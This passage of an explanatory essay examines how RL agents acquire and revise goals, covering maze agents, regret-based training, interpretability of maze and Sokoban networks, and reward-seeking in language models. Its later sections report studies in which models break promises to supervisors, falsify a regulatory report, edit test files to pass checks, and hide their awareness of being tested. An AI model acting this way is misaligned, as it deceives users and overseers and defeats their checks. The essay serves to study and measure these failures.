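To find out which features the agents preferred, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that shared a feature, such as being red. Some features had much more influence than others. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. On average, shape mattered more than colour. Crosses had the most influence and black had the least, probably because the maze walls are also black.

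Agents trained on a second goal kept much of their preference for features of the first. For example, an agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, and it also valued crosses. This was true on average, whether or not the two goals shared a feature.

When the goals did share a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned less about the new feature. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Some learning curves suggest that agents had little reason to learn the new feature because they were already getting the reward. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered, but it did not drop for some agents, because they already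 pursued objects with one of the new goal's features.

Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". If a rat has already learned that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the rat learns little about the light.

### A formula for the changes

Brown and Young propose a model, latent policy gradients, that reproduces these effects with ten numbers for each agent instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. It describes each object by a list of features φ, with a 1 for every feature the object has and a 0 for every other. A second list, w, holds the ten numbers that training changes. The value of the goal object and the probability of reaching it are

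$$v = \phi \cdot S w, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

The saliency matrix S sets how easily the agent learns about each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. In the simplest case, S is the identity matrix, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its features.

Training in the model pushes w in whichever direction increases

$$J = p + \tau\,h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

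The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second rewards some randomness, and τ sets its importance. Without it, the value of the goal would grow for ever. Differentiating step by step gives

$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau v)\,p\,(1-p)\,S^T\phi$$

Two things follow from this. The change stops when v reaches 1/τ, which is therefore the target value for any goal. And every change is a multiple of the same list, $S^T\phi$, so the final values must have the form $w = w_0 + \alpha S^T\phi$, where $w_0$ holds the values before this stage of training. Setting v equal to the target and solving for α gives

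$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^T\phi \rVert^2}\, S^T\phi$$

Training makes up the difference between the goal's current value to the agent and its target value by dividing that difference among the goal's features. Geometrically, this is a projection that moves w to the nearest point where the goal has the target value.

Suppose S is the identity, the target value is 2 and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross adds 2, split equally, so red and cross get 1 each. A black cross is then already worth 1 because of its shape, so training on it adds only 1 more, with 0.5 going to black and another 0.5 to cross.

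| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Black cross | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The second row shows all three effects of earlier training. Red is still worth 1, although there was nothing red in the second stage. Cross is worth 1.5, compared with 1 for an agent that trained on only one of the goals. Black is worth 0.5, half its value for an agent that trained only on the black cross. The agent should prefer its old goal to its new one, because a red cross is worth 2.5 and a black cross 2.

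The model also explains why order matters only when the goals share a feature. Training on a blue diamond and a red cross, in either order, gives all four features a value of 1. Modeling features with unequal effects requires a different S. If S doubles the effect of crosses and leaves the effect of red unchanged, training on a red cross adds 1.6 to an object's value for being a cross and only 0.4 for being red.

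In Brown and Young's fitted S, crosses are the most influential feature by a wide margin, but diamonds rank below both red and blue, so shape doesn't always beat colour. The fitted table also shows some confusion between features. For example, training on diamonds makes circles more attractive, and training on crosses makes rings less attractive.

### Order, random seeds and other limits

The evidence for persistence is stronger than the evidence for order effects. Brown and Young measured the average mismatch between predicted and actual choices, where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.3679. Their full model scored 0.1513. A version that included only the last goal did much worse, at 0.2041, but one that included both goals and left out their order scored 0.1534, almost as good as the full model. The toy example suggests why. Training on both crosses at once would give red and black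 0.67 each and cross 1.33, which isn't very far from the values in the second row. Order mattered somewhat more when they fitted the models to one-stage agents and used them to predict two-stage agents. The full model then scored 0.1851, and the version without order scored 0.2018.

All of these agents had the same convolutional network design and learned with PPO in one kind of maze. With a different design, colour might matter more than shape. Brown and Young also mention research suggesting that these effects might weaken if the agents trained for much longer.

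Another limitation is that they trained each agent only once, with one random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the particular mazes it trains on. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) shows how much the seed can matter. In Langosco and colleagues' test, an agent trained on a yellow line went for a yellow gem instead of a red line 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents to follow up this result. They first noticed that shrinking the picture to the agent's resolution made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time, so the original test wasn't entirely fair. They built a simpler maze without this problem, and most agents still preferred the yellow gem.

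But many agents preferred a green line to the yellow gem, while others, which differed only in their random seed, preferred the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain much of this difference by how computer images store colour. An image stores red, green and blue separately, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking only for green or only for red. Which one it learns is arbitrary. An agent that looks for green will also pursue a green line, and an observer who thinks in terms of human colours could mistake this for a preference for shape over colour.

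They also trained 512 agents on a white line and found some that behaved unlike all the rest. For example, only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining good at mazes.

The red, green and blue objects in Brown and Young's mazes each use a single colour channel, so this confusion shouldn't arise there. Brown and Young also average over many training histories, which makes a lucky seed less of a worry. I would be more careful with individual cases, such as the agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, because another seed might have given a different result.

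### Whether a preference for red is a goal

Shah and colleagues define an agent's behaviour as consistent with a goal if it amounts to doing some task well, whether or not the network represents the goal or "desires" it. An agent that reliably goes to crosses meets this definition easily. It also has a goal in the stricter sense, as the corner-seeking mouse did.

An agent that likes red things and crosses may have one goal rather than two. It may want to reach the target, and use colour and shape as evidence of which object that is. Similarly, a person who has lost a red umbrella might walk towards a red coat or a black umbrella without valuing redness. Brown and Young interpret the saliency matrix as a measure of how similar two objects are for the network, which fits this reading quite well. On this reading, the second stage of training broadens what counts as the target.

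The persistence results partly show that features can change separately. Training on a black cross can raise the value of crosses without changing the value of red. But this is a change in only one direction, and the results would look the same if the agent had changed what it takes to be the target. Sternberg's criterion would also require a change that lowers the value of red without affecting crosses.

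The agents may also respond to particular combinations of features. Brown and Young compared how well two sets of scores could fit each agent's choices. Scores for single features left a mismatch of at least 0.1247, and separate scores for whole objects lowered that minimum to 0.0921. Some of this gain comes from having more than twice as many numbers to adjust, but some probably reflects real combinations, such as an agent liking red crosses more than its liking for red and for crosses would predict.

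Objects appeared at random distances, so the scores don't show how much further an agent would go to reach a red cross. Experimenters could test this trade-off by deliberately varying the distances, as with the farm robot. Researchers have also looked for separate goals inside the network of a cheese-seeking maze agent, so they don't have to rely on its choices alone.

So far, these agents provide stronger evidence of several learned attractions than of several goals. The blue diamond and the red cross are the most promising candidates for two separate goals, because they share no features and the agent had learned to reach each for its own sake.

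### Training against the worst case

Designers who want an agent to pursue only what they reward can include training situations in which other goals fail, but they may not know which situations those are. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose choosing training levels automatically by the agent's regret, the gap between the best possible expected return on a level and the agent's own expected return.

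Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. Ignoring discounting and cheese found by chance, a mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce this mouse. If the cheese is somewhere else in 99% of the mazes the mouse meets after training, its average falls to 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem generalises this example. If the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best possible average, ordinary training can end with an agent that pursues the wrong goal, though the theorem doesn't estimate how likely this is.

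Minimax regret training is instead designed to minimise the agent's largest regret on any level. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it isn't. An adversary that picks levels to maximise regret would therefore keep picking ones with the cheese outside the corner, and the mouse could no longer do well by ignoring the cheese.

The second theorem guarantees that this works if training gets close enough to the optimum. An agent that can see which level it is in could act optimally in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. An agent within 0.01 of this has a regret of at most 0.01 on every level, so its average regret over any mixture of those levels is also at most 0.01. The guarantee assumes that the adversary can produce the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. The second assumption may be harder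 to meet outside a game, because designers are most likely to have written the reward badly for unusual situations.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. In the first, cheese was usually in the corner, in the second it was usually on a dish, and the third was a version of the keys and chests game. With ordinary training, agents misgeneralised until about 10% of levels distinguished the goals in the corner and chest games, and about 1% in the dish game. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

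They compared this with two regret-based methods. The simpler one stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them. The other also makes small random edits to stored levels. In the corner game, every version of these methods worked when only 1% of the original levels distinguished the goals. With exact regret values, the editing method worked in all three games at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to 1 in 100,000. In another experiment that started with no distinguishing levels, it could still succeed if its edits could create some.

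However, exact regret values are rarely available. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that computing them requires the optimal policy, which is what training is meant to find. The practical version in the grid worlds replaced the best possible return on a level with the best return the agent had ever achieved there. This can badly underestimate regret. If an agent has never opened more than one of three chests, a level on which it opens one looks mastered. In the chest game, the editing method did worse than ordinary training when it used these estimates.

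*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) addresses this problem and states the usual guarantee. If the agent and the adversary reach an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy alone, the agent can solve every solvable level. Real training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

Regret also reveals a goal only if pursuing it reduces reward. A mouse that preferred red cheese to yellow cheese when both were equally far away would have no regret, so the adversary would not target that preference.

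### When further training removes an old goal

Under some conditions, further training does replace a goal. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained mice in an open grid where the cheese was sometimes in the top left corner and sometimes in a random place. In a typical run, 60% of the grids had randomly placed cheese. The mouse first learned to drift up and left, whatever was in front of it. Next it learned to take a shortest route to the corner, passing through the cheese when such a route allowed it. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. Each stage lasted a long time, and the mouse switched between them fairly suddenly.

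In the middle stage, the mouse went for the cheese only when that added no steps to its route, though it can look as if it had two goals. By the last stage, the corner no longer attracted the mouse. Elliott and colleagues could check its moves in all 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, and the policy was close to optimal overall. They didn't test it in a grid with no cheese, which might have shown whether the corner still had some influence.

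The corner lost its value here because going there often meant missing the cheese. Brown and Young's agents had no such experience in the second stage unless a distractor was present. For example, an agent that had learned to reach red crosses might then train in mazes that contained only a black cross. Preferring red never lost it any reward in those mazes, so training gave it no incentive to stop.

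Their formula for mazes with a distractor makes the difference clear. Take the agent with a value of 1 for red and 1 for cross, and train it on a black cross with a red cross in the same maze. The red cross is worth 2 to it and the black cross 1, so the model predicts that it will go to the wrong one about 67% of the time and the right one about 24% of the time. The first update is then proportional to

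$$0.76\,(\text{black} + \text{cross}) - 0.67\,(\text{red} + \text{cross})$$

Black gains 0.76, red loses 0.67 and cross gains only 0.09. Without the distractor, black and cross would gain equally and red would lose nothing.

Shah and colleagues observed a slower correction in an agent that never stopped learning. The agent was rewarded for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. As it became better at chopping, it cut down nearly all of them and then spent a long time earning almost nothing. Eventually it learned to leave trees standing when they were scarce. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees to extinction, and further training could not help it.

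Further training therefore tends to add new preferences and change the weights of old ones, and it removes an old preference mainly when acting on it reduces the agent's reward. An agent trained on one goal at a time can thus accumulate several preferences, even if no one rewards it for having more than one. But the trainer, not the agent, makes all these revisions.

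## Evidence from inside trained networks

If a mouse goes to cheese in one maze and to a corner in the next, its choices may not show whether it has two goals or one rule that produces both results. Researchers can learn more by examining the network itself. The weights stay fixed after training, but for every picture the network computes a large set of temporary numbers, called activations, which it uses to choose a move. Experimenters can read these numbers, overwrite some of them and watch what the agent does.

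### A mouse that sometimes goes for the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did this with one of the networks Langosco and colleagues had trained. Turner, of shard theory, supervised the project. The network has 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese can be anywhere, this mouse sometimes goes to it, sometimes heads for the top right instead, and in a few mazes reaches neither.

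To find out what decides this, Mini and colleagues ran the mouse through 10,000 random mazes. They kept those in which the cheese was outside its training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, which they call the decision square. This left about 5,000 mazes. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so anyone who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time:

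- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased. The model makes a little over a third fewer errors than always guessing the same outcome, but it still gets more than one maze in six wrong. The first distance matters most. Dropping it lowers accuracy to 75.9%, while dropping either of the others leaves accuracy close to 82%.

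Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues, as shard theory predicts. They find the effect of straight-line distance especially telling, because a mouse that planned its route would respond only to the number of steps. The effect therefore suggests that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit. This part is less secure, because when they repeated the analysis on 13 of Langosco and colleagues' networks, including this one, with about 550 mazes each, the straight-line distance to the cheese had no effect in three and the opposite effect in a fourth.

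The distance from the decision square to the corner, used alone, predicted the mouse's choice no better than always guessing "cheese". If the mouse were weighing the cheese against the corner, it should be more willing to give up the corner when the corner is farther away. The distance to the corner might still matter in combination with other distances, but the mouse seems more likely to be responding to cheese under certain conditions than comparing it with the corner.

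### Swapping activations between mazes

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that works like a rough map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through pictures of these channels and found 11 in which the high values move with the cheese.

A channel can track the cheese's location without affecting the mouse's moves, so they also ran the network on a second maze, copied the activations of the 11 channels, and pasted them in while the network was processing the first maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, this swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and otherwise the mouse should act as if the cheese had moved.

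Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 40% is a stronger result than it seems, because two cheese locations often call for the same first move, and the mouse often ignores real cheese too. The 11% means the channels also carry information other than the cheese's location.

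Mini and colleagues got a weaker result in another version of the test, in which they measured the average change in the mouse's move probabilities over all the open squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels swapped | Same cheese location | Random cheese location |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese matters only for the cheese channels, as it should, but about 70% of their effect remains when the cheese hasn't moved. Mini and colleagues suspect that they happened to pick channels that strongly influence the mouse's moves in general.

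### Redirecting the mouse with one number

Mini and colleagues changed just one of the network's 32,768 activations, setting a point in channel 55 to +5.5, a large positive value. The mouse then often walked to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese.

This works best for places near the route from the mouse's starting point, at the bottom left, to the top-right corner. The further a target is from that route, the less likely the mouse is to go there, though the edit helps somewhat at every distance. To measure this, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, chose a target, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to it. In one size of maze, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. The score is an average per move, so a score of 0.65 on a ten-step path means about a 1.3% chance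 (0.65¹⁰) of making all ten moves without a detour. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of finding cheese that the 11 channels don't include.

Mini and colleagues also made a "cheese vector" by taking the network's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a "top-right vector" in a similar way, by comparing a maze in which they had opened a path further into the top-right corner with the original maze. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't drive the mouse away. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, they got both effects.

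Most of these edits probably change what the mouse perceives rather than what it wants. Subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its old position. The edit to channel 55 likewise seems to make the mouse perceive the cheese in a different place. These edits are like the false notice about the hens in the farm robot example, not the penalty that made eggs less attractive. Mini and colleagues suggest that the top-right vector raises the priority of the corner, which would be a change of motive. But the vector comes from a maze with a newly opened path, so it may only make the corner look easier to reach.

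### Two goals or a set of spatial rules

A sceptic could describe the same mouse without mentioning two goals. The mouse might move up and to the right by default, and turn towards cheese that is nearby or in a familiar part of the maze. The 82.4% figure is not evidence against this description, because behaviour that followed fixed rules about distances would be just as predictable.

The edits count against the simplest version. When a mouse travels through unfamiliar corridors to reach the place marked in channel 55, it is steering towards an outcome, at least in the part of the maze where the edit works. Cheese is therefore a reasonable candidate for a standing goal.

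The evidence that the mouse has the corner as a goal is weaker than the evidence for the cheese. Mini and colleagues have a vector that strengthens the mouse's attraction to the corner, but they did not find channels that represent the corner as a destination, as they did for the cheese. In some mazes the unedited mouse stops short of the corner, as one would expect from a general drift toward it.

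The two vectors also do not quite satisfy Sternberg's criterion. At a decision square, the mouse has to choose between two branches, so making it less likely to take one tends to make it more likely to take the other. A better test would measure the pull of the corner in mazes with no cheese, and the pull of the cheese in mazes with the corner walled off. If subtracting the cheese vector weakened only the pull of the cheese, and some other edit weakened only the pull of the corner, there would be a good case that the network has a separate part for each. For now, the network appears to contain one goal that researchers have partly located, and a tendency towards the corner that may be another.

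### Plans inside Sokoban players

Sokoban requires thinking further ahead than the mouse's maze does. It is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game from reward alone, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. Unlike the mouse's network, this one has a memory that carries over from one step to the next.

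Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained probes, simple classifiers that take the network's activations as input. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would next step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether a box would next leave it and in which direction. Together, the predictions show a route across the board before the agent has taken it. The routes grow over several rounds of computation, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some cases, the network forms a route that is blocked and then replaces it, but the evidence that it evaluates its plans consists mostly of such examples.

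They tested the third condition by writing a different plan into the network. In 200 levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. With random patterns of the same size, it did so about 30% of the time. Making the agent push a box along a longer route was harder, with success rates from 56% to 81%.

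In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. They found that 59 of its 96 memory channels hold the plan. In a channel for "right", for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will move right. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. Wiping the stored values in these 59 channels lowered the network's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Wiping a random 37 of the plan channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels wiped doesn't explain most of the difference.

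Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal by its own internal reasoning, and say it settles the question of whether such agents exist. The evidence for planning is strong, but their finding about reward is more relevant here. Training penalised every step by 0.1, yet the network's plan channels don't represent path length. The network usually chooses short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The agent's tendency to keep paths short is thus a side effect of how it plans, not the result of a separate goal of being fast.

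These networks can hold several plans at once, including one for a second box that must be moved later, and they can change which box goes to which target. Because all these plans serve the single goal of solving the puzzle, the networks are revising plans rather than goals. Sokoban would reveal more about goals if some targets were worth more than others and experimenters could observe how the network chose between competing paths.

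### The objection from multiple realisability

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can find goals by looking inside a network, because different mechanisms can produce the same goal, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Suppose a small network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and goes right if the result is positive and left if it is negative. With an input of 1, the weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both give 6, so both networks go right. The weights (2, −3) and (−2, 3) both give −6, so both go left. Neither weight alone indicates which way a network will go, and no cutoff on a weighted sum of the two separates the networks that go right from those that go left.

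To test the idea, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the probes may be at fault, and classifying points is a goal only in a weak sense. Even if the result is right, it concerns only weights. Anyone can tell the four networks above apart by giving them an input and checking the outputs. Mini and colleagues also studied how a network responds to inputs. They changed one thing in the maze, saw which activations changed, and edited those. Their method doesn't require two networks to pursue cheese by the same mechanism.

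Different networks may also be more alike than the objection suggests. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and connections in four other networks they trained independently, though all had the same design and played the same game.

The objection is stronger when applied to a single network. If a network pursues cheese by several mechanisms, researchers who find one and switch it off can't conclude that the goal is gone. The paper's second point also applies to the mouse, which might be searching for something yellow without representing cheese. Moving the cheese can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the yellow object moves too.

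### Larger models

Similar experiments can fail in a language model. Arghal and colleagues recorded GPT-OSS-20B's activations on a grid where the goal or the agent had been moved, then pasted them into a single layer while the model worked on the original grid. The model's next move didn't change in any of 456 trials, whereas changing a single activation could turn the mouse round. The model may still represent its goal internally. The description of the original grid was still in its input, so other layers could probably recover the true positions.

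The companies that build the largest models have become less ambitious about explaining them fully. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced such a change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). At Anthropic, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a shift from complete accounts of a model's mechanisms to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their text reveals less of it. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and use monitors that inspect a model's activations.

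One of the newer tools translates activations into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested and didn't say so. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, and these may not be true, so they checked the cases by other means. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. Such a signal could help catch cheating, but a model can register that it is cheating without wanting reward for its own sake.

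Tools that change behaviour are more useful for studying goals. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons in open-weight language models can steer behaviour about as well as methods that require extra training. Finding one such neuron for each of two goals would be substantial progress towards meeting Sternberg's criterion. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous information, and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If the same is true of goals, a goal that disappears from a model's behaviour after further training may still be in the network.

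## Language models trained with reinforcement learning

A large language model, unlike a maze-running mouse, learns about graders and AI training from text before it receives any reward. Experimenters can therefore change what it believes about its grader to test whether it pursues reward.

### Four sources of a model's motives

Developers usually train a language model in several stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which includes much about how honest people, cheats and exam candidates behave. It then learns to imitate example answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning, where the reward comes mainly from a reward model, which has learned to predict which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

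If the finished model keeps a promise to a user, it may have learned to do so from novels, from the example answers or from a reward model that gave honest answers higher scores. It may even keep promises despite automatic checks that rewarded breaking them.

The mathematics shows why the final behaviour doesn't reveal how much reward contributed. A common form of this training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started with. In the ideal case, the result is

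$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, β sets the size of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose breaking a promise has a reward of 1, keeping it has a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. A model that starts by breaking 10% of its promises ends up breaking 45%, while one that starts at 1% ends up at 7%. The rewards are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the earlier stages of training.

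Researchers can isolate the effect of one training stage by varying it and holding the others fixed. Anthropic researchers, for example, gave pretrained models further training on one of two sets of invented documents. One set depicted the company's model Claude as driven to maximise reward, and the other was written against reward hacking. If copies trained on each set then went through identical reinforcement learning, any difference between them would come from the documents. The sets also differed in size, with 149.9 million tokens (words or parts of words) in the first and 92.3 million in the second, so the difference might not come from content alone.

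Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, instead varied the amount of reinforcement learning. They compared checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different points in a stretch of reinforcement learning. OpenAI used this stretch to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues put a note about the grader in the prompt, like the notices for the farm robot, and found that models often recognise the note as a test. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated a conflict between grader and user as a trap and wrote the code in the user's preferred style. It could have done so out of loyalty to the user or to please whoever was running the test.

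They therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. Another language model wrote about 4,600 documents for each belief, including news articles, academic papers and company memos, all set in a world where the belief was true. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models responded to it, because the models being trained could have copied those responses.

The beliefs concerned harmless matters of programming style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list in one line with a list comprehension, or add the items one at a time in a for-loop. If a model learns that its grader rewards comprehensions and starts to write more of them, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Early trials had this problem. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded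 that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted them.

The solution was to set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define the grader gap as

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

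where f is a feature such as comprehensions, ¬f is its opposite, G is the grader and D is the other party. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean that the model sided with users.

A gap of zero can mean that neither party affects the model's behavior, or that both affect it equally and their influences cancel in each copy. The measure therefore gives the relative influence of two parties but can't show how many motives a model has.

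### Results from the o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints using three style features and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little, a fictional European law. For each checkpoint they retrained 36 models, one for every combination of party pair, feature and direction, and then gave these models 14 kinds of coding task.

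On average, the checkpoints sided with the grader more as training went on. The gaps between the other parties stayed small and changed much less. This matters because if later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, their response to every party should have grown.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its coding task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

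| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.21 |

The last column gives the difference in log-odds between the two rates, calculated from the rounded percentages. Højmark and colleagues use this scale, where the log-odds of a rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), for their main comparisons. It is useful because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit in percentage points. The odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high under one belief as under the other for the late checkpoint, and about twice as high for the early checkpoint.

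The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The belief that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty had no comparable effect when the grader favoured completing the task. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty.

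In a second test, the model faced penalties unless it falsified figures in a regulatory report. Its beliefs about the grader again made a large difference late in training but only a small one early on.

Honesty therefore seems to be mostly a means to reward for the late checkpoint. It kept its word when it believed that doing so earned reward, much as the hypothetical mouse switched to gems when it learned of a new scoring rule. This is a change of plan in response to new information, and the underlying motive may not have changed.

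The result doesn't show that grader approval was the model's only goal. A model could care about honesty, finishing tasks and approval, with approval strong enough to decide this conflict. The experiment tested only one level of harm to the supervisor from the broken promise. If researchers varied that harm, a model that cared about honesty should become more reluctant to break the promise as the harm increased, even if its beliefs about the grader stayed the same.

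### Models with known loyalties

Nobody knew in advance what o3 was pursuing, so Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on models whose goals they had chosen. They told the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to act on behalf of the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and kept the runs in which it did. They then removed the instruction from those runs, had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own aim, and trained a new copy of the model on the edited runs.

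On short Python problems, the method correctly identified the loyalty of all three models. For example, the model trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 points for comprehensions. But on three other kinds of coding task, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader.

Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, and point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. Training moved the model towards users, but not enough to reverse this preference. The result may still be an accurate measurement of a model with two loyalties, since the maze agents that learned a second goal also kept much of their attraction to the first. But a researcher who relied on the sign of the gap would have missed the loyalty to users that the training was supposed to create.

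A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Their reward depended on passing the tests for coding problems, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. The next table gives the average grader gap for comprehensions on short Python problems.

| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
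| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned more than a single narrow behavior. Learning only to tamper with test files would not explain a change in how a model builds lists. Redwood Research also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more deeply, which matches the measurements. However, the documents described OpenAI's graders, and Kimi K2.5 comes from another company, so its gap could be smaller partly because it treated the documents as not applying to it.

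### How far to trust the grader gap

The false documents may not be equally believable. An automatic grader that checks for double quotation marks is plausible, but company executives who issue orders about them are less so. This difference could inflate the grader gap at every checkpoint, but it can't easily explain why the gap grew, since the documents were the same for every checkpoint. It is also a weaker objection to the honesty experiment, where the wishes attributed to the leadership were ordinary.

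The extra training may also change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the intended belief, and Højmark and colleagues didn't compare the models broadly before and after. A model can learn a fact and fail to recall it during a complicated task, so a small gap might mean either that the model isn't seeking reward or that it didn't recall what it had learned. More capable models may notice that somebody has planted a belief, in which case the method would have the same weakness as a note in the prompt.

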